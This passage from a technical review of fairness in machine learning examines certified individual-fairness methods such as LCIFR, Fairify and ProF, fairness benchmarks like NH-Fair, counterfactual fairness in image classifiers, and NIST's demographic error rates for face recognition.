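where δ is the permitted chance of failure and γ is the share of all pairs in the smallest set. It does not depend on how complicated the metric is. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, a million sets that each hold at least 10% of the pairs need about 17,000 answers if τ is 0.1 and δ is 5%. A trillion such sets need only about 31,000. But if the smallest set holds 1% of the pairs and τ is 0.05, even a million sets need about 670,000 answers, which is a lot to ask of a panel.

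Training is also computationally difficult because the algorithm, a version of the switching method from the census benchmark, has to look for a violated set at every step. Searching a trillion sets one by one is impractical, and Kim and colleagues prove, under a standard assumption from cryptography, that no efficient search method works for every collection of sets.

Kim and colleagues' training theorem covers linear models, not neural networks. A developer can still use their method to correct a finished network's scores for a fixed list of people, but the guarantee then covers only those people. Kim and colleagues contrast their approach with Rothblum and Yona's approximate metric fairness (2018), which is meant to protect every sufficiently large group but assumes that the developer knows the whole metric.

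### Searching for a similar person who is treated differently

*Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations* (Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues, 2020) replaces the distance with a yes-or-no rule for similarity that a regulator can read, and requires that similar people get the same decision. For example, two people count as similar if they match on every categorical attribute except race and each of their numerical attributes differs by at most α.

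Their method, LCIFR, divides the work in two. A data producer trains an encoder f, and a data consumer trains a classifier on the resulting representation. The producer wants no entry of the representation to differ by more than δ between similar people. For each person x in the data, an optimizer searches all similar people, including ones who don't exist, for the x′ who breaks this limit by the most. It then adjusts the encoder to lower

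prediction loss + γ × max(largest difference between f(x) and f(x′) − δ, 0)

where γ is now the weight of the penalty. If x has the representation (0.4, 0.9), the worst x′ has (0.7, 0.8) and δ is 0.1, the largest difference is 0.3 and the penalty applies to the excess of 0.2. The consumer does something similar, training the classifier against the most damaging shift of up to δ in the representation. SenSR, an earlier method by Yurochkin, Bower and Sun, also trains for robustness, in its case to changes within a "sensitive subspace" of the inputs.

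The optimizer can miss an exception, so one may exist even when the search finds none. A proof has to cover all similar people at once.

### Bounding a network's output

The cheapest way to do this is to pass a range of inputs through the network layer by layer. Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate it with a network that has two inputs and two hidden neurons:

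h₁ = max(0, x₁ + 6x₂),  h₂ = max(0, x₁ − 6x₂),  y = 1 − 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂

The decision is yes if y is at least 0. The protected attribute x₁ runs from 0 to 8, and x₂ from −1 to 1. Each sum inside the brackets therefore lies between −6 and 14, so each hidden neuron's output lies between 0 and 14, and y between −1.8 and 1. If this whole range were on one side of zero, everyone in the region would provably get the same decision.

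The calculated range of y is wider than the true range, −0.6 to 1, because the two neurons can't both reach 14 at once. The first reaches it only if x₂ is 1, and the second only if x₂ is −1. This network is unfair, since the input (4, 0) gives 0.2 and (8, 1) gives −0.6. But if the constant in the last formula were 1.7 instead of 1, y would never fall below 0.1 and the network would be fair. The calculated range would then be −1.1 to 1.7, which wouldn't prove that the network is fair.

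An exact verifier treats each neuron as either off (zero) or on. Once every neuron's state is fixed, the network is linear and easy to check. However, 45 neurons have 2⁴⁵ combinations of states, or about 35 trillion. Solvers can rule out many combinations together, but the worst-case running time still grows exponentially with the size of the network.

### Certificates for one person at a time

Ruoss and colleagues certify one person at a time, which keeps the problem small. For an applicant x, the producer uses mixed-integer linear programming, which handles the on and off states exactly, to compute the largest distance ε between x's representation and that of any similar person. The consumer then proves that every point within ε of x's representation gets the same decision. The consumer doesn't need the similarity rule or the applicant's original data. The table shows the share of people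 in the test data who got a certificate.

| Dataset | Similar people may differ in | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, LCIFR | Certified, standard | Certified, LCIFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census) | Some categories | 83.3% | 83.1% | 79.9% | 100% |
| Adult (census) | Some categories, and numbers slightly | 83.3% | 81.3% | 47.5% | 97.6% |
| German credit | Some categories, and numbers slightly | 76.0% | 70.0% | 68.0% | 95.5% |
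| COMPAS | Some categories, and numbers slightly | 65.6% | 63.7% | 30.9% | 75.6% |
| Law school | Some categories | 84.4% | 84.4% | 25.6% | 51.1% |
| Law school | Some categories, and numbers slightly | 84.4% | 84.5% | 11.6% | 28.9% |

The law school figures are low partly because Ruoss and colleagues gave the fairness penalty a small weight there. A person without a certificate may still be treated fairly, since the box of radius ε also contains points that correspond to no real person.

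The check took between 0.02 and 1.23 seconds per person on average, depending on the dataset. A bank could therefore run it for each new applicant and refer any cases that fail to a loan officer. But the encoders had at most one hidden layer of 20 neurons, followed by logistic regression. Ruoss and colleagues also acknowledge that the scheme fails if the producer ignores the similarity rule or deliberately learns a discriminatory representation.

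### Checking every possible applicant

*Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) tries to prove that a network is fair for all possible inputs. A network passes if any two people who differ only in protected attributes would get the same decision. Fairify looks for a pair that violates this, which requires two copies of the network, one for each person.

Fairify first divides the possible inputs into pieces, for example by splitting each attribute's range into short intervals. Within a small piece, many neurons are always off, so Fairify can remove them without changing any decision there. A solver then searches the reduced network for an unfair pair. If the solver takes longer than 100 seconds, Fairify also removes neurons that stayed off in 1,000 simulated cases. This second removal can change some decisions, so any proof covers only the smaller network, and the developer would have to use that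 version for the proof to apply. One unfair pair in any piece shows that the network is unfair, but proving it fair requires a proof for every piece.

Biswas and Rajan tried this on 25 networks for census income, German credit and bank marketing data. The networks had between 10 and 318 neurons, tiny by current standards. The solver decided only one of them in 30 hours when given the whole problem at once. With half an hour for each network, Fairify found 19 unfair, proved none fair and left 6 undecided. The paper counts the 19 as "verified", meaning decided. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, give the same totals but describe the 19 more clearly as falsified.

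The undecided networks were mostly the deeper ones. Five of the six had at least six layers, while a network with 318 neurons in five layers was found to be unfair. For several of the six, Fairify had examined less than 0.1% of the pieces when time ran out. More time might settle some of these cases. Zhang and Sun report that for one of the six, after about three hours, 15 of 21 pieces examined contained an unfair pair, which would make that network unfair too.

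A single unfair pair is weak evidence of how many people a network treats unfairly. One of the German credit networks had unfair pairs in 2 of its 201 pieces, and another had them in 195. A pair can also combine values that no real applicant would have, because Fairify allows any combination within each attribute's range. Ma and colleagues give a more informative measure for networks from this benchmark and a similar one. Changing sex altered the decision for 2.7% of the people in the census dataset, changing race for 4.2%, and changing age for 21.6%.

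### Starting fair and trying to stay fair

Since trained networks almost never pass, Zhang and Sun start from one that does. They set the weights to random values close to zero, so that the network hardly responds to any input, and let Fairify prove it fair. They then train it with a change to the data. Each time training uses a record, it keeps the true value of the protected attribute with probability

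e^γ / (e^γ + k − 1)

and otherwise substitutes another of the k possible values at random. With two values, γ = 0 amounts to tossing a coin, and γ = 1 keeps the true value 73% of the time. The method looks for a γ at which the updates that would make the network depend on the protected attribute cancel out on average.

The networks had five hidden layers with 124 neurons in total.

| Dataset (attribute) | Time to prove the starting network fair | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy after fair training | Accuracy, standard training |
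|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census (race) | 38.1 minutes | 75.4% | 83.2% | 83.3% |
| Bank marketing (age) | 4.2 minutes | 71.0% | 88.5% | 89.0% |
| German credit (sex) | 2.3 minutes | 75.6% | 75.0% | 75.5% |
| COMPAS (race) | 12.0 minutes | 55.6% | 67.8% | 72.5% |
| Health (sex) | 14.9 minutes | 68.0% | 80.7% | 80.7% |
| Law school (sex) | 14.5 minutes | 73.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |

On the credit data, the starting network was already as accurate as the trained ones. On the other datasets except COMPAS, fair training came close to the accuracy of standard training. A hundred passes of fair training through the census data took about 122 seconds, 2% longer than standard training, while LCIFR took 497 seconds. Zhang and Sun also trained a network with 8.4 million weights on the census data, and it reached 84.9% accuracy.

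After training, changing the protected attribute did not change the decision for anyone in the test data. On the law school data, Zhang and Sun report that the share of people whose decision stayed the same was 25.6% for standard training and 51.1% for LCIFR, and they conclude that these networks treat many people unfairly. Ruoss and colleagues published identical figures for the share of people certified to be treated fairly. If Zhang and Sun's figures are also certified shares, the comparison exaggerates the difference, because people without a certificate may still be treated fairly.

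The proof is also weaker than "certified" suggests. The central theorem shows only that a fair network "is expected to be" fair after an update, meaning on average over the random substitutions. It also assumes each update is small enough for a linear approximation. A later proposition omits both qualifications and describes the result as guaranteed.

Zhang and Sun limit how often an update can stray from its average. With 64 records per batch, the chance that an update strays by more than one record's standard deviation is at most 1/64, or 1.6%. But a hundred passes through the census data take about 40,000 updates, so this limit allows hundreds of such deviations. They have proved that the starting networks are fair for all inputs, but for the trained networks, the strongest evidence is the result on the test data.

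### Repairing a network after training

Ma and colleagues' method, ProF, starts from a network that is already trained and unfair. It takes 100 people from the training data and defines a neighborhood around each one, made up of everyone similar to that person. ProF first adjusts the earlier layers to narrow the range of internal features within each neighborhood. It then solves for the smallest change to the last layer that puts each neighborhood's whole range of outputs on one side of zero.

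Tighter bounds allow a smaller change to the network. In the two-neuron example, the last layer gives both neurons a weight of −0.1. A repair that relies on the simple ranges has to shrink both weights to about −0.036 before y is provably at least 0 for everyone. ProF's bounds account for how the two neurons depend on the same inputs, so the weights only have to shrink to −0.051. Shrinking them to −0.0625 would be enough, so even ProF changes the network more than necessary.

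The networks came from Fairify's benchmark and a similar one. The table averages nine combinations of dataset and protected attribute.

| | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair neighborhoods among the 100 people | 9.2% | 0% |
| People in the full dataset treated unfairly | 10.6% | 0.43% |
| Randomly generated inputs treated unfairly | 4.8% | 0.33% |

Only the zero in the first row is proved. The other results are measurements, but they compare well with the best competing method, which left 3.0% of people in the full dataset treated unfairly. Four programs that search for unfair cases still found, on average, between 5% and 16% as many as before the repair. ProF took 18 seconds on average and lowered accuracy by 2.3 percentage points.

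The number of on-or-off choices in the final calculation depends on how many people are in the repair set, not on the size of the network. This should help with larger networks, but Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation could still take exponentially long.

### What changing only the protected attribute leaves out

Zhang and Sun's definition, like the basic definitions in Fairify and ProF, compares people who are identical except for a protected attribute. In Dwork and colleagues' terms, this sets the distance between such people to 0 and the distance between any other two people to 1. Two women whose incomes differ by one dollar can then get opposite decisions without violating the definition.

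A much easier way to satisfy the definition is to withhold the protected attribute from the network, which then passes for every input without a verifier or special training. If a bank has bought a network that expects the attribute, it can enter the same value for everyone. In the hiring example, the company that deleted the group column but kept each applicant's district would get a perfect certificate while accepting 90% of group A and 10% of group B. Zhang and Sun do not include a network without the attribute in their comparison, so their results do not show what the method achieves beyond deleting a column.

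The definition can even rule out treatment that fairness through awareness allows. For example, the college that adjusts its metric for a 100-point disadvantage in test scores would treat two applicants with the same score differently because of their group, and Fairify would report the pair as unfair.

Biswas and Rajan also offer a stricter version, in which similar people may differ slightly in other attributes, such as by five years of age. Suppose two people still count as similar when their weekly working time differs by one hour. If the condition has to hold for every input, someone who works 40 hours must get the same decision as someone who works 41, who must get the same decision as someone who works 42, and so on up to the maximum. Only networks that ignore working hours altogether pass. The Lipschitz condition avoids this by letting the probability of approval change gradually.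 LCIFR and ProF avoid it by certifying only some people, so decisions can change somewhere between them.

A regulator could account for a proxy in the rule, for example by counting two people as similar even if they live in different districts. Ruoss and colleagues' rules are flexible enough for this. But someone has to identify the proxies first, and a network that ignores them also loses whatever legitimate information they carry.

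### Counterfactual fairness in photographs

Counterfactual fairness requires that the decision would be the same if the protected attribute and everything it causes had been different, so testing it takes more than changing one column of the data. It is hard to test on photographs because nobody can photograph the same person with a different sex.

Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, used an editing model to make such images, changing features like facial hair and the jawline in photographs of celebrities while trying to leave everything else unchanged. Five people then checked the 720 edited photographs and kept 230. The researchers used these to test networks that recognize blond hair, and measured equalized odds between the sexes on the original photographs.

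| Method | Accuracy | Decisions changed by the edit | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 95.5% | 10.3% | 47.1 points |
| Pairing penalty | 94.1% | 2.5% | 51.0 points |
| SenSeI | 95.3% | 8.0% | 52.3 points |
| LASSI | 91.1% | 9.7% | 31.8 points |
| Counterfactual distillation | 93.1% | 4.4% | 13.2 points |

The pairing penalty pushes the network to represent each photograph and its edited version in the same way. It removed three quarters of the changed decisions, but the gap between the sexes did not shrink. The gap appeared to grow by 4 points, but this is less certain because such gaps vary a lot between training runs. SenSeI, a method for individual fairness, also left the gap slightly wider than standard training did. LASSI, another such method, narrowed the gap but lost more accuracy.

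Jung and colleagues attribute the result to features, such as hair length, that correlate with sex but are not caused by the physical traits they edited. A network that can no longer use the jawline may rely more on hair length. To check this, they edited hair length alone, which changed 15.3% of the standard network's decisions and 20.4% of those made by the network trained with the pairing penalty. They also prove that, under their causal assumptions, a counterfactually fair network's equalized-odds gap cannot exceed its sensitivity to such features. If these features can shift the probability of the answer "blond" by at most 0.2, the gap is at most 20 percentage points.

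Earlier studies on tabular data had found that counterfactual fairness could also produce group fairness. Jung and colleagues suggest that images differ because the attribute means something different in them. In a table, sex is usually a recorded fact that no other column causes, whereas in a photograph it is a set of visible traits that correlate with other visible traits for many reasons.

Their method, counterfactual distillation, first trains an ordinary network as a teacher. A second network then learns to represent both versions of a photograph as the average of the teacher's representations of them. The teacher relies less on hair length than a network trained with the pairing penalty does, and some of this reduced reliance carries over to the second network. Editing hair length changed only 10.9% of its decisions. However, MFD, a method that targets group fairness directly, came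 fairly close without training on any edited photographs. It had a gap of 19.0 points and an accuracy of 94.4%, and the edit changed 4.6% of its decisions.

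## How the methods compare in large tests

Most of the results so far come from researchers who compared their own method with a few others. These comparisons can favor the new method, because researchers tend to tune their own method more carefully than the others. A benchmark reduces this problem by running many methods on the same data, with equal effort spent on tuning each one.

### Earlier benchmarks

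In *MEDFAIR*, Zong and colleagues (2023) compared eleven algorithms on nine medical imaging datasets and found that methods for reducing bias did not make networks significantly fairer than standard training did. Two more benchmarks followed in 2024. FFB mainly covered methods from before 2021, and ABCFair covered only tabular data. Tan and colleagues criticize FFB for tuning the methods too little and ABCFair for using fixed settings, because a badly tuned method can look worse than it is.

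### NH-Fair

NH-Fair (2026), a benchmark by Tan and colleagues, covers 13 methods and seven image datasets. The methods include resampling, penalties, adversarial training, Group DRO, last-layer retraining and output adjustment. For each method and dataset, Tan and colleagues allowed 100 to 200 trials to find a good optimizer, learning rate, weight decay and method-specific settings. They tuned standard training in the same way. The project took over 10,000 hours on A100 graphics processors. All the networks started from a pretrained ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, and the results are averages over five runs.

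The table compares standard training with three of the methods. RandAugment randomly rotates, shifts or otherwise alters the training images, without using group membership. FSCL trains the network to give members of the same class similar representations, whatever their group. GapReg adds a penalty on a fairness gap. Each cell shows the average accuracy in percent, then the accuracy gap between the two groups in percentage points. For the two skin datasets, HAM10000 and Fitz17k, AUC replaces accuracy.

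| Dataset: prediction (groups) | Standard | RandAugment | FSCL | GapReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA: wavy hair (sex) | 86.57 / 6.76 | 86.72 / 6.80 | 85.61 / 7.35 | 85.62 / 5.90 |
| UTKFace: sex (white or non-white) | 92.75 / 2.26 | 93.19 / 2.34 | 93.52 / 2.10 | 92.53 / 1.91 |
| FairFace: race (sex) | 66.76 / 0.87 | 68.37 / 1.44 | 65.42 / 1.66 | 65.02 / 1.92 |
| Facet: visible face (sex) | 67.55 / 4.31 | 67.83 / 3.78 | 67.79 / 3.61 | 67.01 / 6.26 |
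| HAM10000: malignant (age) | 88.35 / 4.11 | 89.09 / 4.99 | 89.40 / 3.71 | 84.97 / 3.07 |
| Fitz17k: malignant (skin tone) | 89.74 / 2.92 | 91.29 / 2.51 | 90.71 / 2.22 | 89.59 / 1.84 |
| Waterbirds: species | 85.63 / 2.87 | 86.09 / 3.14 | 86.83 / 1.10 | 86.45 / 1.47 |

Most fairness methods did not reliably beat well-tuned standard training. Only RandAugment improved accuracy for both groups on more than four of the seven test sets.

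Penalties improved the parity scores but often lowered accuracy. The equalized-odds score is 100 minus the groups' average difference in how often the network classifies members of each class correctly, so 100 means no difference. On CelebA, GapReg raised this score from 81.9 to 93.9, while accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.6%. On HAM10000, the score rose by about 11 points, but AUC fell from 88.4 to 85.0, and the worse-served age group lost about 2 points.

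A method could also improve one fairness measure while worsening another. On Facet, GapReg raised the equalized-odds score from 96.5 to 98.9 but widened the accuracy gap from 4.3 to 6.3 points. This can happen when the groups have different base rates. Suppose a network correctly classifies 90% of negatives and 50% of positives in both groups, so equalized odds holds exactly. Its accuracy is 82% in a group with 20% positives and 74% in a group with 40% positives.

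### Does data augmentation make networks fairer?

Tan and colleagues conclude that data augmentation "consistently delivers parity gains without sacrificing utility", but their results support the claim about utility better than the claim about parity. RandAugment raised average accuracy on all seven datasets, and accuracy for the worse-served group rose on six and stayed the same on HAM10000. The accuracy gap narrowed only on Facet and Fitz17k and widened on the other five, though by less than 0.1 points on CelebA and UTKFace. The equalized-odds score improved on four datasets, stayed the same on one and fell slightly on two.

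The favorable verdict comes from the rule for choosing and judging models. For standard training, the rule takes the model whose accuracies for the two groups are closest to the best accuracy that any standard model achieved for each group. It then sorts the models from every other method into zones:

- **Optimal:** both groups have higher accuracy than with standard training.
- **Sub-optimal:** the worse-served group gains and the better-served group loses.
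- **Degradation:** both groups lose.
- **Unwanted:** the better-served group gains and the worse-served group loses.

If a method has any models in the optimal zone, the rule picks the one with the smallest gap, even if that gap is larger than with standard training. On CelebA, RandAugment raised accuracy from 83.76% to 83.89% for the worse-served sex and from 90.52% to 90.69% for the other. This counts as "fairness without harm", although the gap grew slightly. RandAugment landed in the optimal zone on all seven datasets, which is strong evidence that it does no harm but much weaker evidence that it makes accuracy more equal.

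This result is still useful, because RandAugment avoids levelling down and needs no group labels. But FSCL more often raised accuracy and narrowed the gap together. It did both on five of the seven datasets in the table, though it lost about a point of accuracy on CelebA and FairFace.

The rule for selecting models also affects how well the penalties appear to perform, because it is based only on accuracy in each group, not on equalized odds or demographic parity. A developer who needed equalized odds might choose a different GapReg model from the same search, with a better score or a smaller loss of accuracy. Cruz and Hardt avoided this problem on tabular data by comparing models at the same permitted gap.

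### How firm the ranking is

Across all methods and datasets, models fell in the same zone on validation and test data in only slightly more than half of the cases. Last-layer retraining on balanced data was in the optimal zone on all seven datasets in validation but on only two in the test, possibly because it had used the validation data for retraining. RandAugment was the only method whose zone never changed.

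Tan and colleagues also ranked the methods on each dataset and tested whether the average ranks differed significantly. With 13 entries (standard training and 12 methods) and only seven datasets, two average ranks must be about 6.9 places apart for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. The test can therefore miss even substantial differences, so finding no significant difference between most methods and standard training does not prove that they are equally good.

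Small test sets add to the uncertainty. For most datasets, the test set is a random tenth of the images. For HAM10000, that is about 1,000 images, of which about 140 show malignant lesions, and these are split between two age groups. A change in the gap from 4.1 to 5.0 points could easily be due to chance.

The tuning results are useful whichever method a developer prefers. The choice of optimizer affected both accuracy and fairness, and the best optimizer varied by dataset. On CelebA, SGD, the simpler optimizer, gave higher accuracy and smaller gaps than Adam, while Adam did better on Fitz17k. A comparison that uses one optimizer for every method and dataset can therefore favor some methods by accident. Pretraining raised accuracy, especially on small datasets, but did not consistently narrow the gap. Batch size, weight decay and network depth mattered less.

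### Why Waterbirds is too easy

In NH-Fair, 10 of the 13 methods improved both accuracy and the equalized-odds score on Waterbirds, a set of bird images with misleading backgrounds, but none improved both on CelebA. Last-layer retraining raised accuracy on Waterbirds from 85.6% to 89.8% and the equalized-odds score from 66.5 to 97.8. On FairFace, however, it lowered accuracy from 66.8% to 63.2% and widened the gap between men and women.

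A likely reason is that the Waterbirds problem has a single, known cause, which balanced data can correct, while gaps between groups of people often have several causes. Tan and colleagues warn that a method may work less well on demographic gaps than its Waterbirds results suggest.

Waterbirds also shows why a small accuracy gap can be misleading. With standard training, accuracy on the two backgrounds differs by 2.9 points, but within each kind of bird the gap averages 33.5 points. A land background raises accuracy on landbirds and lowers it on waterbirds, so the differences mostly cancel when the two kinds are combined.

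### Do larger models have smaller gaps?

Large vision-language models can answer questions about images without training for the specific task. Their much larger and more varied training data might make them fairer. Tan and colleagues tested twelve of them with questions such as whether the person in a photograph has wavy hair. The table gives averages over the five datasets other than the two skin datasets. Size is in billions of weights.

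| Model family | Sizes | Average accuracy | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 7, 13, 34 | 68.2%, 69.9%, 70.8% | 3.9, 5.7, 7.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7, 32, 72 | 77.4%, 72.7%, 78.4% | 2.9, 7.7, 3.4 |
| Gemma 3 | 4, 12, 27 | 67.3%, 73.5%, 75.8% | 10.5, 2.1, 3.2 |
| Llama 3.2 | 11, 90 | 74.5%, 76.0% | 10.1, 11.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 | 78.7% | 5.1 |

In every model family with several sizes, the largest model was more accurate than the smallest, but it had a smaller gap only in the Gemma family. The choice of family often affected the gap more than the choice of a larger model did. At around 30 billion weights, for instance, the average gap was 3.2 points for Gemma and more than 7 for LLaVA and Qwen.

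The small networks with standard training averaged 79.9% accuracy and a gap of 3.4 points on the same five datasets. None of the twelve large models was more accurate on average. The comparison favors the small networks because only they had trained on each task. The large models did better on some tasks. Gemma's largest model, for example, identified sex in UTKFace photographs with 97.3% accuracy and a gap of 0.9 points, compared with 92.8% and 2.3 points for the small network. All twelve are open models from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for today's strongest models.

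A useless model can also have high parity scores. CLIP, an older model that matches images to captions, had an equalized-odds score of 98.7 on Facet but an accuracy of 33%. A model that always gave the less common answer would have about the same accuracy and would satisfy equalized odds perfectly.

### Searching for a fairer architecture

A network's architecture, meaning the type and arrangement of its layers, can also affect fairness. In *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, Dooley, Sukthanker and colleagues (2023) used a program to search for architectures and training settings that made face recognition both accurate and fair. On two large collections of celebrity photographs, the best networks it found were more accurate and fairer than other high-performing architectures and than existing networks with fairness methods added. The advantage carried over to other datasets and protected attributes.

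In the face recognition experiments of Cherepanova and colleagues, by contrast, penalties that equalized accuracy for people in the training data barely helped with new people. A search can judge each candidate network on data it was not trained on, which a penalty on the training data cannot do. But the search has to train many networks, and a candidate can still look fair on the validation data by chance, so the final choice must be tested again on new data.

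### Gender Shades and the two kinds of recognition error

Public concern about commercial face analysis grew after *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Buolamwini and Gebru tested three companies' programs for identifying a person's sex. They used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The error rate was as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never above 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

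Those programs assigned people to one of two classes. Face recognition instead computes a similarity score for two photographs and declares a match if the score is above a threshold. It can wrongly match photographs of two different people (a false match) or fail to match two photographs of the same person (a missed match). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, measures both kinds of error in algorithms that developers submit.

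NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes missed matches and false matches to different causes. Missed matches depend strongly on image quality. Poor lighting can leave dark skin underexposed, and a camera at a fixed height can capture very tall or short people at a bad angle. False match rates differ between groups even when the photographs are excellent, because an algorithm may rate two different people from one group as more similar than two different people from another, possibly because the first group was underrepresented in the training data.

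Better cameras can reduce missed matches, but they don't solve the problem of false matches. Raising the match threshold reduces false matches but causes more missed ones. According to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a system normally uses one threshold for everybody because it usually cannot adjust it to the person in the photograph.

### False matches in NIST's latest results

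*Face Recognition*, a NIST presentation (Grother, June 2026), gives results for one algorithm comparing photographs of men aged 20 to 35. The threshold was set for an overall rate of one false match in about 33,000 comparisons. The rate was about 1 in 24,000 for two men born in Poland, about 1 in 1,600 for two born in Vietnam, and about 1 in 1,550 for two born in Ghana, roughly 15 times the Polish rate. False matches between men from different parts of the world were usually much rarer.

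These differences matter more when a system searches a database for a match. If it compares the photograph with each of N people separately, and each comparison has a false match rate of FMR, then

chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ

Suppose someone searches for a young man who is not in a database of 500 young men from his own country. At the rates above, the chance of a false match is about 2% for Poland and 28% for Ghana. An operator would normally set a stricter threshold for searches, which lowers both figures but may not remove the difference. Some algorithms search in other ways, so NIST tests searches separately.

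The search test covers women and men born in East Asia, South Asia, West Africa and Eastern Europe. NIST uses country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity, so the groups do not correspond to American racial categories. For each algorithm, Grother set the threshold so that about 1 in 500 searches for Eastern European women who were not in the database gave a false match. With one algorithm at that setting, about 1 in 16 searches for East Asian women falsely matched another East Asian woman. The corresponding rate for Eastern European men was about 1 in 1,300.

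The makeup of the database explains part of the 31-fold difference between East Asian and Eastern European women. It held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women, so a search for an East Asian woman had over three times as many chances to produce a false match. If false matches increase in proportion to the number of people, this accounts for a factor of about 3.4 and leaves a roughly ninefold difference.

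The gap in false match rates between groups varies greatly from one algorithm to another. In one of NIST's examples, the rate for East Asian women is about 200 times the rate for European women, while in another no group's rate is more than three times as high. Grother notes that some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces, which fits the idea that training data matter. But NIST tests the algorithms without seeing how they work, so one cannot tell from its results whether a fairness method helped keep a gap small.

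NIST's 2019 study had already found large differences between algorithms. *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019) reports that searches of 1.6 million American mugshots produced more false matches for African American women, though not with every algorithm. The most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reported in September that gaps between groups persist in the latest results for comparing two photographs.

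### Missed matches

Missed matches follow a different pattern. Grother describes a test of a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI, with a database of 1.6 million people and 3.8 million searches. The algorithm was most accurate for people between 30 and 60 when the first photograph was taken. Men were generally easier to recognize than women, but among young teenagers, girls were easier to recognize than boys. Ten years after the first photograph, the algorithm missed 15.5% of these girls and 22.3% of these boys. Some other algorithms did much better, so the size of the problem depends on the algorithm as well as on how faces change with age.

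Which error matters more depends on the use. At a building entrance, a missed match means an employee has to try again or show a pass. In a police search, a false match can put an innocent person under suspicion. Police in Michigan and New Jersey arrested Robert Williams and Nijeer Parks after face recognition wrongly identified them. In 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition, after a system in its stores produced thousands of false matches.

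### Large ratios and small differences

When error rates are low, one group's rate can be many times another's even though the absolute difference is small. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* reports that false match rates are often more than 100 times higher for the worst-served group than for the best-served one, while absolute differences are often below 1 percentage point. For a single comparison, such as unlocking a phone, the difference between a false match rate of one in a million and one in 10,000 may hardly matter. In searches of 10,000 similar people, the lower rate would produce a false match about 1% of the time and the higher rate about 63% of the time.

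Even two ratios of error rates can rank algorithms differently. Suppose one algorithm has false match rates of 1, 1, 1 and 8 per 100,000 comparisons in four groups, and another has rates of 1, 1, 10 and 10. The highest rate is 8 times the lowest for the first algorithm and 10 times for the second, so the first looks fairer. But NIST also divides the highest rate by the geometric mean of all the rates. This gives about 4.8 for the first and 3.2 for the second, so the second looks fairer. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) likewise describes research that found no single measure can reliably assess demographic bias. A buyer therefore needs the actual error rates for each group, at the threshold and database size that the system will use.
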